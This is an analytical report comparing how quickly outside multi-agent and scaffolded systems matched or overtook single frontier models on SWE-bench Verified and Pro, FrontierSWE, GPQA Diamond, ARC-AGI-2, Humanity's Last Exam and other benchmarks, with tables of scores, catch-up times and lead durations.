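| 30 Apr 2025 | Zencoder | best-of-n | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o4-mini, o3 | 70.0% | o3, 69.1% | 14 | 15 | builder |
| 15 May 2025 | Refact.ai | multi-agent | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3, o4-mini | 70.4% | o3, 69.1% | 29 | 4 | builder |
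| 19 May 2025 | TRAE | best-of-n | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini, o1 | 70.6% | o3, 69.1% | 33 | 3 | builder |
| 3 Jun 2025 | Refact.ai | multi-agent | Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini | 74.4% | Claude Opus 4, 73.2% | 12 | 9 | builder |
| 12 Jun 2025 | TRAE | best-of-n | Three Claude models, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.2% | Claude Opus 4, 73.2% | 21 | 53 | builder |
| 4 Aug 2025 | EPAM AI/Run | unclear | Claude Sonnet 4 | 76.8% | Claude Opus 4, 73.2% | 74 | 56 | builder |
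| 1 Feb 2026 | Agyn | multi-agent | GPT-5, GPT-5-Codex | 72.4% | Claude Opus 4.5, 80.9% | 69 | never led | builder |
| 6 Apr 2026 | Blitzy | multi-agent | – | 66.5% (Pro) | GPT-5.4, 57.7% | 32 or fewer | 64 or fewer | builder, checked by Quesma |
| Jul 2026 | Zenith | multi-agent | GPT-5.5 | first place (FrontierSWE) | Claude Fable 5 | 52 or fewer | – | builder |

### The first agents

Claude 2 scored its 1.96% with a search program that picked out files that looked relevant, after which the model wrote a patch in one go. In March 2024 the start-up Cognition announced Devin, an agent with its own editor, command line and browser, which solved 13.86% of a random quarter of the tasks. SWE-agent followed within weeks and solved 12.47% of the full benchmark, according to SWE-bench's news list.

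Both are single agents, so teamwork did not contribute to the sevenfold jump. Most of it came from the working loop. In the leaderboard data from *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (Martinez and Franch, 2025), GPT-4 scores 2.8% on the Verified tasks in one entry and 22.4% in another, where it runs inside SWE-agent.

Multi-agent systems appeared on the smaller SWE-bench Lite that summer. Aide, a code editor from the company CodeStory, reached 40.3% with what its developers called a swarm. Each agent was responsible for one function or class and could ask other agents for information about theirs. To change anything, an agent had to justify the edit to another agent playing the user. The system ran the tests after every edit and fed the results back. Claude 3.5 Sonnet explored and planned. Both it and GPT-4o proposed edits, and GPT-4o's were preferred about 65% of the time. Tasks took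 about five minutes on average, and hard ones took close to fifteen.

The announcement is undated, but the Claude version it names came out on 20 June 2024. The developers expected to reach 51% within a few weeks. Isoform, another small company, set a Lite record of 55% in January 2025. Interest then moved to the Verified tasks, and the last Lite entry dates from June 2025.

### Many attempts with one model

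Anthropic reported a score of 49.0% on SWE-bench Verified for an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 22 October 2024. A week later OpenHands, an open-source agent, scored 53.0% with the same model and a better set of tools. This is the shortest catch-up time in the record, and again a single agent achieved it.

The larger gains came from repeated attempts. CodeStory's Midwit agent ran many attempts at each task with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, searched them for the most promising patch, and reached 62.2% in December. In February 2025, AgentScope also sampled several solutions from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and chose between them using a version of the open model Qwen2.5 trained for that purpose. It scored 63.4%, the highest of any submission using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to Martinez and Franch. Scaffolding and selection had added more than 14 points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score in under four months.

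Newer models made much of that effort unnecessary. In July 2025 the SWE-bench team released mini-SWE-agent, a minimal loop of about 100 lines of Python that the team now uses to compare models. It scored 65% with one attempt per task, more than Midwit or AgentScope.

OpenAI announced a score of 71.7% for its next reasoning model, o3, on 20 December 2024, the day before Midwit's entry. It released o3 to customers in April 2025, in a version that scored 69.1%. Midwit therefore beat every model that developers could buy at the time, but not the best model announced. The same is true of every outside entry in the table until June 2025.

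### The combinations of 2025

Most of the record entries in the first half of 2025 generated several patches and used a model to choose one. W&B Programmer, from Weights & Biases, ran five attempts with o1 and compared them. Augment used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to write the patches and o1 to pick one.

Zencoder's entry is the best documented, because its developers published scores for the individual agents as well as the whole system. Four agents worked on each task in parallel, making one attempt each. Some ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and others on o4-mini, with different tools and strategies. OpenAI's o3 then acted as a critic and chose the patch to submit. *Zencoder Leads SWE-bench Verified with 70% Success Rate* reports that the best single agent solved 66.6% of the tasks, the whole system solved 70.0%, and the system would have solved 78.6% with a perfect critic.

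The team solved 17 more tasks than its best member. On another 43, at least one agent had written a correct patch, but o3, the critic, chose an incorrect one. The critic captured a little over a quarter of the possible 60-task gain. This was enough for first place, which Zencoder (2026) recalls holding for about two weeks.

Three more combinations reached 70% within three weeks. Refact.ai's agent scored 70.4% and Devlo's 70.2%, each using three models. ByteDance's TRAE scored 70.6% by having o1 choose between patches from three other models. Four teams with different designs scored within three tasks of one another, which suggests that selection could then add little more to the performance of that spring's models.

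Claude Opus 4 ended this phase on 22 May. Anthropic gave it a simple set of tools, and it solved 73.2%, more than any of the combinations had. Refact.ai then used Claude Sonnet 4 with o4-mini to reach 74.4% on 3 June, and TRAE reached 75.2% nine days later by adding Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 to its pool. TRAE led until August, when the software company EPAM submitted a system built on Claude Sonnet 4 that scored 76.8%. That was still the top score on 18 September, the cut-off date for *What's in a Benchmark?* (Martinez and Franch, 2026). OpenAI launched GPT-5 between those dates at 74.9%, already behind EPAM's system, which used an older model.

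These successes came from a small part of the field. The Verified leaderboard had 99 entries by July 2025, and the median score was 46.9%, 28 points below the top. Most new systems scored far below the record on the day they appeared. Any particular system was unlikely to overtake a new model, even though one of them probably would soon. Small companies set many of the records, and they had a commercial reason to submit as soon as a new model made one possible.

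Martinez and Franch found no single architecture behind the top scores. Submitters did not have to explain how their systems worked, so the "type" column is based partly on brief descriptions. More top entries combined several models than used one, until the Claude 4 models came out and scored nearly as well on their own.

### The laboratories' own parallel scores

Anthropic also published best-of-n results for its own models at launch that were far higher than anything on the leaderboard. It had a model attempt each task many times, discarded patches that broke existing tests, and used a scoring model to choose from the rest.

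| Model | Launch | One attempt | Many attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 Feb 2025 | 62.3% | 70.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22 May 2025 | 72.7% | 80.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 Sep 2025 | 77.2% | 82.0% |

The first of the high scores leaves out a few tasks that did not run on Anthropic's systems. All three scores count as same-day overtakings by the model's own developer, so the statistics on outsiders exclude them. They do make Zencoder's first place less notable, since Anthropic had announced 70.3% two months earlier.

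They were also an early indication of what single models would score later. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 80.2% with many attempts in May 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 became the first single model to reach that score in one attempt 186 days later, when it scored 80.9%.

### Agyn, a team that did not catch up

*Agyn* (Benkovich and Valkov, 2026) resembles an ordinary software team more closely than any of the record entries do. It has four agents. A researcher studies the issue and writes a specification, an engineer changes the code and runs the tests, and a reviewer comments on the proposed change line by line. A manager decides which agent works next, and the other three communicate only through it. Each agent has its own copy of the working environment. A task ends when the reviewer approves the change, however many rounds that takes. The manager and researcher run on GPT-5, and the engineer and reviewer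 run on GPT-5-Codex.

Agyn's team of agents solved 72.4% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5 alone solved 65.0%, or 37 fewer tasks, in mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold. With OpenHands, a richer scaffold that also used one agent, GPT-5 solved 71.8%, only three fewer tasks than Agyn.

Single models had improved by the time Agyn's result appeared. In the same month, the SWE-bench maintainers ran the current models through mini-SWE-agent, a 100-line loop. Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, lists Claude Opus 4.5 first at 76.8%, followed by Gemini 3 Flash and MiniMax M2.5 at 75.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 at 75.6%. GPT-5's successor, GPT-5.2, scored 72.8%, slightly more than the 72.4% Agyn achieved with a team built around GPT-5. The highest published score for a single model was Opus 4.5's 80.9%, 8.5 points above Agyn's.

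Agyn's pool was six months old, which is probably the main reason. TRAE and Refact.ai had set their June records with models that were two to three weeks old. Benkovich and Valkov also built Agyn for daily use and did not tune it for the benchmark. Its agents sometimes improved neighbouring code, or added tests that a working team might welcome but that do not count towards the benchmark score. Early on, the manager agent would also wait for agents that had already finished.

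### Why the Verified series ends in February 2026

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores on 23 February 2026 and asked other developers to do the same, citing faulty tests and contamination (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026).

The company audited 138 of the 500 tasks, choosing ones that o3 did not solve reliably in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the audited tasks. The most common fault was a test that accepts only one way of writing the fix. In one task from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the hidden test imports a function called get_annotation, but that name does not appear in the issue. In other tasks, the tests check for behaviour that is not described in the issue, such as a SymPy task that describes one bug but has tests covering three.

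Contamination means a model has seen the test material during training. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about the tasks, and each could recall some of them in detail. GPT-5.2 produced the exact fix for one issue after seeing only a fragment of it. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from another fix word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash recited a task when given only the task's ID.

The faulty tasks amount to about 82, or 16% of the benchmark. A system that solved every sound task and none of the faulty ones would score 83.6%. Single models later scored well above that. CodeSOTA, a site that collects benchmark results, lists Claude Mythos Preview at 93.9% in April 2026, and LLM Stats' SWE-bench Verified page lists Claude Fable 5 at 95.0%. To score 95%, a model must pass at least 57 of the 82 tasks that OpenAI's reviewers judged extremely difficult or impossible. Some of these tasks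 may have been easier than the reviewers thought, but a model could also pass them by remembering the original fix, including what the function is supposed to be called.

Faulty tasks affect teams as well as single models. A reviewing agent can check whether a patch works, but it cannot detect that a hidden test requires a certain name, so it may well approve a sound patch that then fails. Above about 80%, better checking could improve scores only slightly, and higher scores reflected a model's training data more than teamwork.

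### SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement. OpenAI's auditors found some contamination in it too, but less often, and no model could reproduce a complete fix.

In a chart dated 6 April 2026, the software company Quesma (2026) listed four single models within 1.5 points of each other: GPT-5.4 at 57.7%, GPT-5.3-Codex at 56.8%, Qwen 3.6 Plus at 56.6% and MiniMax M2.7 at 56.2%. Two scaffolded systems scored higher. WarpGrep v2, a code-search tool from the company Morph that works alongside the main model, reached 59.1% with GPT-5.3-Codex, 2.3 points more than that model alone. Blitzy, a platform that coordinates many coding agents, scored 66.5%, a result that Quesma checked. It led GPT-5.4 by 8.8 points, or 64 tasks, the widest margin by which any outside system in the table beat the best model of its day, apart from the early agents and the entries measured against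 Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

GPT-5.4 came out on 5 March, so outsiders caught up with it in 32 days at most. OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.5, did not regain the lead. The Tech Portal's *OpenAI releases 'GPT-5.5' with major improvement in coding and autonomous task performance* (2026) reports that it scored 58.6% in late April. That was below even WarpGrep's score with the older GPT-5.3-Codex. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol still scored two points below Blitzy.

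Anthropic's models passed Blitzy easily. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected organisations, scored 77.8% on 7 April, one day after Quesma's chart. Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, went on sale on 9 June. LeoDex's *Claude Fable 5 tops Epoch Index, dominates SWE-Bench Pro vs GPT-5.5* gives its score as 80.3%. Blitzy's lead therefore lasted about a day if restricted models are counted, and up to two months if only models on sale are.

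To catch Fable 5, a team of the spring's models would have had to solve many tasks that none of its members had solved alone. Zencoder's developers ran 15 models on 730 of the public tasks that year. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, solved 52.7% of them, and 69.3% were solved by at least one of the 15. A system that picked a correct patch whenever one of the models had produced one would still have been 11 points behind Fable 5. The true ceiling for a team was somewhat higher, because several models scored lower in Zencoder's runs than in their own developers' runs, and because a system can make repeated attempts or revise a patch.

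The same runs show which models are worth combining. Zencoder measured overlap as the number of tasks both models solved divided by the number at least one of them solved. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3-Codex overlapped by 84%, so pairing them adds little, while Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 overlapped by 68%.

None of the systems in the table has matched Fable 5 on SWE-bench Pro. Sakana AI's Fugu orchestrators also have scores on this benchmark, but they are a separate case.

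### Tasks that take hours

FrontierSWE's tasks are much larger than SWE-bench's. One example is rewriting the version-control program Git in another programming language. Under the current rules, described in Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)*, a model gets up to 20 hours per task in a minimal harness that is the same for all models, and the main score is the average of five runs.

Claude Fable 5 took first place in June 2026. The benchmark's makers, in a post collected by Backlist, called it the biggest jump in capability they had seen since releasing the test and said the model often worked productively for close to 20 hours. In July, the company Intelligent Internet reported that its orchestration harness, Zenith, had moved GPT-5.5, an April model, from fifth place to first. This put it ahead of Fable 5 at most 52 days after Fable 5's launch.

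An agent with a large job tends to build something plausible, run checks it chose itself and stop with parts unfinished. Zenith addresses this problem, which hardly matters on short tasks. An orchestrating model writes the plan and sets up workers and testers for the task. A stage ends only when independent testers have passed it, first with automated checks and then by using the program as a customer would. If the same fault keeps returning, the orchestrator can change the plan, add another kind of tester or write instructions that later workers must follow. It also decides when further work is no longer worthwhile.

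Zenith's developers had earlier compared five harnesses on eight long tasks, using GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The simplest alternative to a single session was a loop that repeatedly starts a new session, each told to find and fix what is still missing. The loop beat the single session on every task, and its score on the Git task rose from 0.16 after the first session to 0.27 after the thirty-sixth. Zenith produced the best result on five tasks and the loop on the other three, but the loop cost more than twice as much per task. Much of the advantage on long tasks may therefore come from rechecking for missing work, which a single agent could also do. How much the orchestrator adds can't be determined from eight tasks, some of them the developers' own.

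### Catch-up times and lead durations

The next table has one row for each single-model record that outsiders had a chance to match. A plus sign marks a record that no outsider matched before a newer model broke it or the benchmark was retired.

| Single-model record | Benchmark | Date | First outside system to match it | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2, 1.96% | SWE-bench | 10 Oct 2023 | Devin | 154 |
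| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 49.0% | Verified | 22 Oct 2024 | OpenHands | 7 |
| o3 as announced, 71.7% | Verified | 20 Dec 2024 | none | 153+ |
| o3 as released, 69.1% | Verified | 16 Apr 2025 | Zencoder | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4, 73.2% | Verified | 22 May 2025 | Refact.ai | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 80.9% | Verified | 24 Nov 2025 | none | 91+ |
| GPT-5.4, 57.7% | Pro | 5 Mar 2026 | WarpGrep or Blitzy | 32 or fewer |
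| Claude Mythos Preview, 77.8% | Pro | 7 Apr 2026 | none | 63+ |
| Claude Fable 5, 80.3% | Pro | 9 Jun 2026 | none in the first table | open |
| Claude Fable 5, first place | FrontierSWE | Jun 2026 | Zenith | 52 or fewer |

Eight of the records were set by models on sale, which excludes o3 as announced and Mythos Preview. Outsiders matched six of the eight. They took a median of 23 days, with a range of 7 to 154 days, counting the two upper limits as actual times. Assuming the two unmatched records would have taken more than 52 days to match, the median for all eight is 42 days.

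The comparison with the frontier has nine cases, because o3 counts once, from its announcement. Outsiders matched five of these records, with a median of 32 days and the same range. Including the four unmatched records raises the median to at least 63 days. The result therefore depends heavily on whether a forecast question counts models the public cannot use.

These counts leave out three launches. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-5 each scored below an outside system on the day they came out, so such systems had no catching up to do. Claude Sonnet 4.5 set a record, but the dates of the rival entries that autumn are too uncertain to use.

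Outside systems held their leads only briefly. For the 11 in the first table whose lead over models on sale and other outsiders can be dated, the median lead is 20 days and the range is 3 to 64, counting Blitzy's upper limit. The typical lead was probably even shorter, because the table leaves out several entries that held first place for about a week in late 2024. Only five of the 11 ever led the frontier, for a median of 10 days and a range of 1 to 56. Another outside system ended eight of the 11 leads. New single models ended the other three: Claude Opus 4 passed TRAE after three days, Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed EPAM after 56, and Anthropic's 2026 models passed Blitzy.

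## How quickly has the same happened on GPQA and other reasoning benchmarks?

On software tasks, outside developers matched six of the eight records set by commercially available single models. On GPQA Diamond, a 198-question science test, they have beaten the best single model only once in three years, excluding Sakana AI's Fugu orchestrators. They did better on reasoning tests where the best models still failed most tasks, especially the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2.

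### GPQA Diamond

The table tracks the best score by a commercially available single model. Developers reported most of the scores themselves, and There's An AI For That, a directory of AI products, collected them. The last column lists systems that use several lines of work to produce each answer and scored higher than the best single model before a newer one took the record.

| Date | Best single model | Score | Combined systems that scored higher |
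|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2023 | GPT-4 | 39% | none |
| 4 Mar 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 50.4% | none |
| 13 May 2024 | GPT-4o | 53.6% | none |
| 20 Jun 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 59.4% | none |
| Sep 2024 | o1-preview | 73.3% | none |
| Dec 2024 | o1 | 78.0% | none |
| 19 Feb 2025 | Grok 3 Think | 84.6% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet with many attempts, 84.8%, after 5 days |
| Jun 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | none |
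| 9 Jul 2025 | Grok 4 | 87.5% | Grok 4 Heavy, 88.4%, same day |
| 12 Nov 2025 | GPT-5.1 | 88.1% | Grok 4 Heavy, already ahead |
| 18 Nov 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 91.9% | Gemini 3 Deep Think, 93.8% |
| 11 Dec 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 92.4% | GPT-5.2 Pro, 93.2%, same day |
| 19 Feb 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.3% | GPT-5.4 Pro, 94.4%, after 14 days; CollectivIQ, 96.4%, after 167 days |
| Sep 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 96.3% | CollectivIQ, already ahead |

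OpenAI announced a score of 87.7% for o3 in December 2024, but the version it released in April 2025 scored 83.3%. No single model on sale beat 87.7% until November 2025.

CollectivIQ is the only combined system in the table that does not come from the laboratories themselves. It is a service for businesses that sends a question to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and up to ten other models, compares their answers and merges them into one. In a press release of 5 August 2026, CollectivIQ (2026) announced a score of 96.4% on GPQA Diamond, using models of the previous generation. The best single model in Vals AI's own runs up to September was Gemini 3.1 Pro, with 95.45%. The two scores differ by about two questions, well within the sampling error of so short a test. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3%, which is even closer, so CollectivIQ is better described as level with the frontier than ahead of it.

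### Why GPQA has so few cases

Single models improved too quickly for most combinations to catch them. Between November 2023 and February 2026, a new model broke the single-model record on GPQA Diamond roughly every 70 days, raising it by about five points on average. A good combination method could gain that much, but researchers mostly tested theirs on cheap models. SLM-MUX gained nine points on GPQA in 2025, but it combined two models that scored only about 51% alone. That year the single-model record on Diamond rose from 78% to 92%.

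By the time the strongest models were good enough for a combination to set records on GPQA Diamond, a better method of combining them could raise scores very little. LabIndex, a site that tracks benchmarks, cites an Epoch AI estimate that about 8% of the Diamond questions, or roughly 16, may be invalid. A system that answered all the valid questions correctly and guessed on the rest would score about 94%, only two points more than Gemini 3 Pro alone scored in November 2025. To reach 96.4%, it would also have to match the answer key on about nine of the 16 invalid questions. Fewer questions may be faulty than Epoch estimated, or models may have learned some of the faulty answers.

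Multiple-choice questions also give a selector little evidence for choosing an answer, because it can't run an answer as it can run a patch. It can only compare the candidates' reasoning and see how often they agree. Small companies have less publicity to gain from GPQA as well, because its main public rankings compare models, while SWE-bench's leaderboard let them submit their systems and be seen at the top.

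### The laboratories' parallel modes

AI labs have often published separate scores for a model alone and for the same model in its parallel mode. Comparing the two scores shows how much the parallel mode adds on different benchmarks.

| Model and parallel mode | Benchmark | Alone | Parallel | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4, Heavy | GPQA Diamond | 87.5% | 88.4% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, Deep Think | GPQA Diamond | 91.9% | 93.8% | 23% |
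| GPT-5.2, Pro | GPQA Diamond | 92.4% | 93.2% | 11% |
| GPT-5.4, Pro | GPQA Diamond | 92.8% | 94.4% | 22% |
| Grok 4, Heavy | Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 38.6% | 44.4% | 9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, Deep Think | ARC-AGI-1 | 75% | 87.5% | 50% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, Deep Think | ARC-AGI-2 | 31% | 45% | 20% |
| GPT-5.2, Pro | ARC-AGI-2 | 52.9% | 54.2% | 3% |

On GPQA, the parallel modes gained less than two points each, compared with up to 14 on the other tests. But they removed 7 to 23% of the single model's errors, which is within the range of 3 to 50% on the other tests. The leads on GPQA are therefore small mostly because the single model left few errors to remove, and they don't show that parallel work suits science questions badly.

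Single models soon reached the same scores without the parallel mode. On GPQA, Gemini 3 Pro beat Grok 4 Heavy's 88.4% after 132 days, and Gemini 3.1 Pro beat GPT-5.2 Pro's 93.2% after 70 days. On ARC-AGI-2, GPT-5.2 passed Deep Think's first score after 23 days. All three took less time than the 186 days a single model needed to match Claude Sonnet 4's many-attempt score on SWE-bench Verified.

### Humanity's Last Exam

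Humanity's Last Exam, a 2,500-question academic test, left much more room for improvement than GPQA in 2025. Grok 4 Heavy led with 44.4% when it launched. xAI reported 50.7% on the text-only questions.

CollectivIQ reported 53.3% on the text-only questions in August 2026. Ten Point Data, which prepared the report on CollectivIQ's results, found no higher text-only score. The result is only 2.6 points above the score xAI had published for Grok 4 Heavy 13 months earlier. Laboratories often publish scores for the full exam instead, so this lead does not show that CollectivIQ had passed the best single model.

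The system was also far too confident. Its expected calibration error, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy, was 0.41, compared with about 0.57 for the single models in the report. If its confidence had been 90% on every answer, an error of 0.41 would mean that it was right 49% of the time.

### ARC-AGI-2

ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles from ARC Prize, an organisation that runs competitions on them. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, in which a rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has two attempts to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In an invented example, much easier than the real puzzles, every first grid contains a grey bar and scattered red squares, and in every second grid the red squares have moved in a straight line until they touch the bar. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that each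 puzzle in the set was solved by at least two ordinary people. Official scores come from 120 "semi-private" puzzles that ARC Prize does not publish.

The puzzles suit combined systems because a system can test a proposed rule on the example grids and try again if the results differ from the correct ones. ARC Prize calls this a refinement loop.

In September 2025 an individual developer, Jeremy Berman, used such a loop to score 29.4% on ARC-AGI-2, when the best single models scored 16%. His article *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again* describes the method, in which Grok 4 first writes 30 sets of plain-English instructions for solving a puzzle. Other Grok 4 agents follow each set on the example grids, and the system scores the set by how many examples they get right. If no set is perfect, Grok 4 corrects each of the best five separately after seeing its mistakes. If that fails too,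 Grok 4 sees the five best sets together and writes five new ones that combine their strengths. The system tries at most 40 sets per puzzle. Berman's earlier system wrote Python programs instead, but the rules in ARC-AGI-2 were often too awkward to express in code.

Kellogg's *Bluesky Thread* (2025) noted on 17 September that individuals held the top two places on the leaderboard. One was Eric Pang, whose system wrote Python and kept a library of useful code from puzzle to puzzle. Both lost their lead two months later, on 18 November, when Google's new Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% and Deep Think 45%. *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025) describes these scores as leaving the two developers' agents far behind.

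Two days later, on 20 November, the small AI company Poetiq announced preliminary results from its own refinement system, which it had connected to Gemini 3 and GPT-5.1 within hours of their release, according to TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025). The system proposes a solution, examines the feedback, revises the solution and decides when to stop. On 5 December ARC Prize (2025) confirmed a score of 54% for the version built on Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 37.6% for Claude Opus 4.5, the best single model by then. Poetiq's system also scored higher than Deep Think, Google's own parallel mode, and cost less, at about $31 per puzzle compared with $77. That was still 38 times the $0.81 per puzzle for Gemini 3 Pro alone.

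Poetiq's verified lead lasted six days. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, and *OpenAI's Answer to Gemini 3*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, gives 52.9% for the model alone and 54.2% for GPT-5.2 Pro. Only the Pro mode passed Poetiq, by less than one puzzle out of 120. Later that month Poetiq scored 75% with GPT-5.2 in its system, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*. That score was on the public puzzles, so it can't be compared directly with the others.

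The next verified record came from another individual, Johan Land. Land's system, described in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026), collects candidate answers from many solvers and has a judge read the full reasoning behind each one, instead of counting votes. It scored 72.9% at $39 per puzzle. Land reports an 18.7-point lead over the best standalone models, listed as GPT-5.2 Pro and "Gemini 3 Pro at 54.0". But 54% is the score of Poetiq's system, and Gemini 3 Pro alone scored 31%. The lead over GPT-5.2 alone, the best single model, was 20 points.

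By reading the candidates' reasoning, the judge solved seven more test grids than a majority vote would have. In all seven, most candidates had agreed on a wrong answer. In one puzzle, nearly every candidate had found the main rule, a kind of stamp repeated across the grid, but the examples didn't show what happens when the stamp reaches the edge. Only one candidate handled the edge correctly. The judge identified this as the only real uncertainty and used its two attempts to submit one answer for each possibility, which would not be possible on a benchmark that allows only one attempt.

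Land also found that refining answers repeatedly made his system worse, because the candidates became too similar. Poetiq and Berman, however, had set their records by refining answers. The results may differ because of how each system chooses its answer. A judge needs varied candidates to choose from, while a refinement loop needs only one candidate that keeps improving.

Single models and the laboratories' parallel modes then took over. Deep Think reached 84.6% in February 2026 and GPT-5.4 Pro 83.3% in March, according to IntuitionLabs. Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, lists GPT-5.5 at 85.0% on 23 April, and ARC Prize's *Results* records the models after that:

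| Date | Single model | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 Jun 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 89.2% |
| 9 Jul 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 92.5% |
| 2 Sep 2026 | GPT-6 | 95.0% |
| 17 Nov 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% |

Two outside systems had similar reported scores on the public puzzles earlier in 2026, 97.9% for Confluence Lab and 95.1% for one from the company Imbue. Land's system scored about three points higher on those puzzles than on the semi-private ones, and solutions to the public puzzles are more likely to be in a model's training data.

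In January 2026 Chollet and colleagues predicted that AI laboratories would build refinement into their own products. The 2026 scores are consistent with that, but the models had probably also seen many puzzles of this kind in training. When ARC Prize tested Deep Think, its reasoning referred to the correct colours for the numbers in the grids, although the prompt had not mentioned colours.

ARC-AGI-3, the successor, gave outsiders even less time to beat single models with a combined system. It consists of small interactive games that the player must learn by exploring. GPT-5.6 scored 7.8% on 9 July 2026. On 2 September, 55 days later, GPT-6 scored 99.95%, which left almost no room for a combined system to do better.

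Catching up took longer on ARC-AGI-1, the original and easier set. Berman led in December 2024 with 53.6%, but two weeks later a preview of o3 scored 75.7% at $200 per puzzle. He took nine months to pass that score, reaching 79.6% at $8.42 per puzzle. The preview's most expensive setting still scored higher, with 88% at an estimated $4,500 per puzzle, according to ARC Prize figures quoted by Willison. Neither of the preview's scores counts as a single-model record, because OpenAI drew several samples for each puzzle.

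### The Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad gives school students six problems that require full proofs. On 19 July 2025, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved five of that year's problems, enough for a gold medal. Two days later, Google DeepMind announced the same result for a version of Gemini Deep Think.

On the day of Google's announcement, two researchers reported that they too had solved five problems, using the publicly available Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Gemini 2.5 Pro Capable of Winning Gold at IMO 2025* (Huang and Yang, 2025) describes their method. The model writes a proof and then tries to improve it. A second instance, told to act as a strict examiner, lists errors and gaps, and the first instance uses the list to correct the proof. The pipeline accepts a proof only after it passes the examination five times in a row. For two of the problems,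 the first version of the system also received a short hint about the approach, such as trying induction.

That month, the mathematics evaluators at MathArena tested Gemini 2.5 Pro by drawing 32 answers per problem and selecting the best. It earned 13 of the 42 points, whereas five complete solutions are worth 35. Repeated checking therefore added far more than selection alone, probably because a flawed proof often contains the right idea and can be repaired.

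Catching up took two days, the shortest time for an outside system on any benchmark so far. The result was a tie, since none of the three systems solved the sixth problem. Unlike most outsiders, the researchers did not need to wait for a new model, because the one they used was already on sale when the problems appeared.

### Short programming problems

The pattern goes back at least to HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python functions that was the standard coding test in 2023. GPT-4 scored 67% at its launch on 14 March that year. By June, *Reflexion* (Shinn et al., 2023) had reached 91% by running the same model in a loop. GPT-4 wrote a function and some tests for it, ran them and, if any failed, wrote a note on what had gone wrong before trying again. In the same study, GPT-4 without the loop scored 80%.

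Single models needed at least a year to reach that level. GPT-4o came close with 90.2% in May 2024, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed it with 92.0% on 20 June. No outside system in the SWE-bench record stayed ahead of single models for that long. Labs released major models less often in 2023 and had not yet trained them to reason at length and check their own work, which is much of what Reflexion added.

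In October 2026, a team of five Qwen3.8-27B models matched Claude Fable 5 on LiveCodeBench Hard, the most difficult part of a benchmark that uses newer problems from programming contests. Qwen3.8-27B is a small open model that is much weaker than Fable 5 on its own, scoring 42.4% on ARC-AGI-2 compared with Fable 5's 89.2%. Contest problems suit small models working together because they usually include sample inputs and outputs, which a system can use to discard programs that fail.

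The team matched Fable 5 between 114 and 144 days after its launch. By then, Anthropic had released Fable 5.1 and OpenAI had released GPT-6, so the team had not necessarily matched the current frontier model.

### How the times compare with software tasks

This table has the same columns as the SWE-bench table and lists only outside systems. "122+" means no single model in the published rankings had passed CollectivIQ by 5 December 2026.

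| Date | System | Type | Models | Score | Best model that day | Days since its score | Days until passed | Run by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By Jun 2023 | Reflexion | single agent | GPT-4 | 91% (HumanEval) | GPT-4, 67% | 88 or fewer | – | builder |
| 21 Jul 2025 | Huang and Yang | multi-agent | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 of 6 (Olympiad) | OpenAI's unreleased model, 5 of 6 | 2 | – | builder |
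| 17 Sep 2025 | Berman | multi-agent | Grok 4 | 29.4% (ARC-AGI-2) | Grok 4, 16% | 70 | 62 | ARC Prize |
| 5 Dec 2025 | Poetiq | refinement loop | Gemini 3 Pro | 54% (ARC-AGI-2) | Claude Opus 4.5, 37.6% | 11 | 6 | ARC Prize |
| By Feb 2026 | Land | best-of-n | – | 72.9% (ARC-AGI-2) | GPT-5.2, 52.9% | 56 or fewer | 63 or fewer | ARC Prize |
| 5 Aug 2026 | CollectivIQ | multi-agent | undisclosed | 96.4% (GPQA Diamond) | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 94.3% | 167 | 122+ | Ten Point Data |
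| 5 Aug 2026 | CollectivIQ | multi-agent | undisclosed | 53.3% (Humanity's Last Exam, text only) | – | – | – | Ten Point Data |
| Oct 2026 | Five-model team | multi-agent | Qwen3.8-27B | level with Claude Fable 5 (LiveCodeBench Hard) | – | – | – | – |

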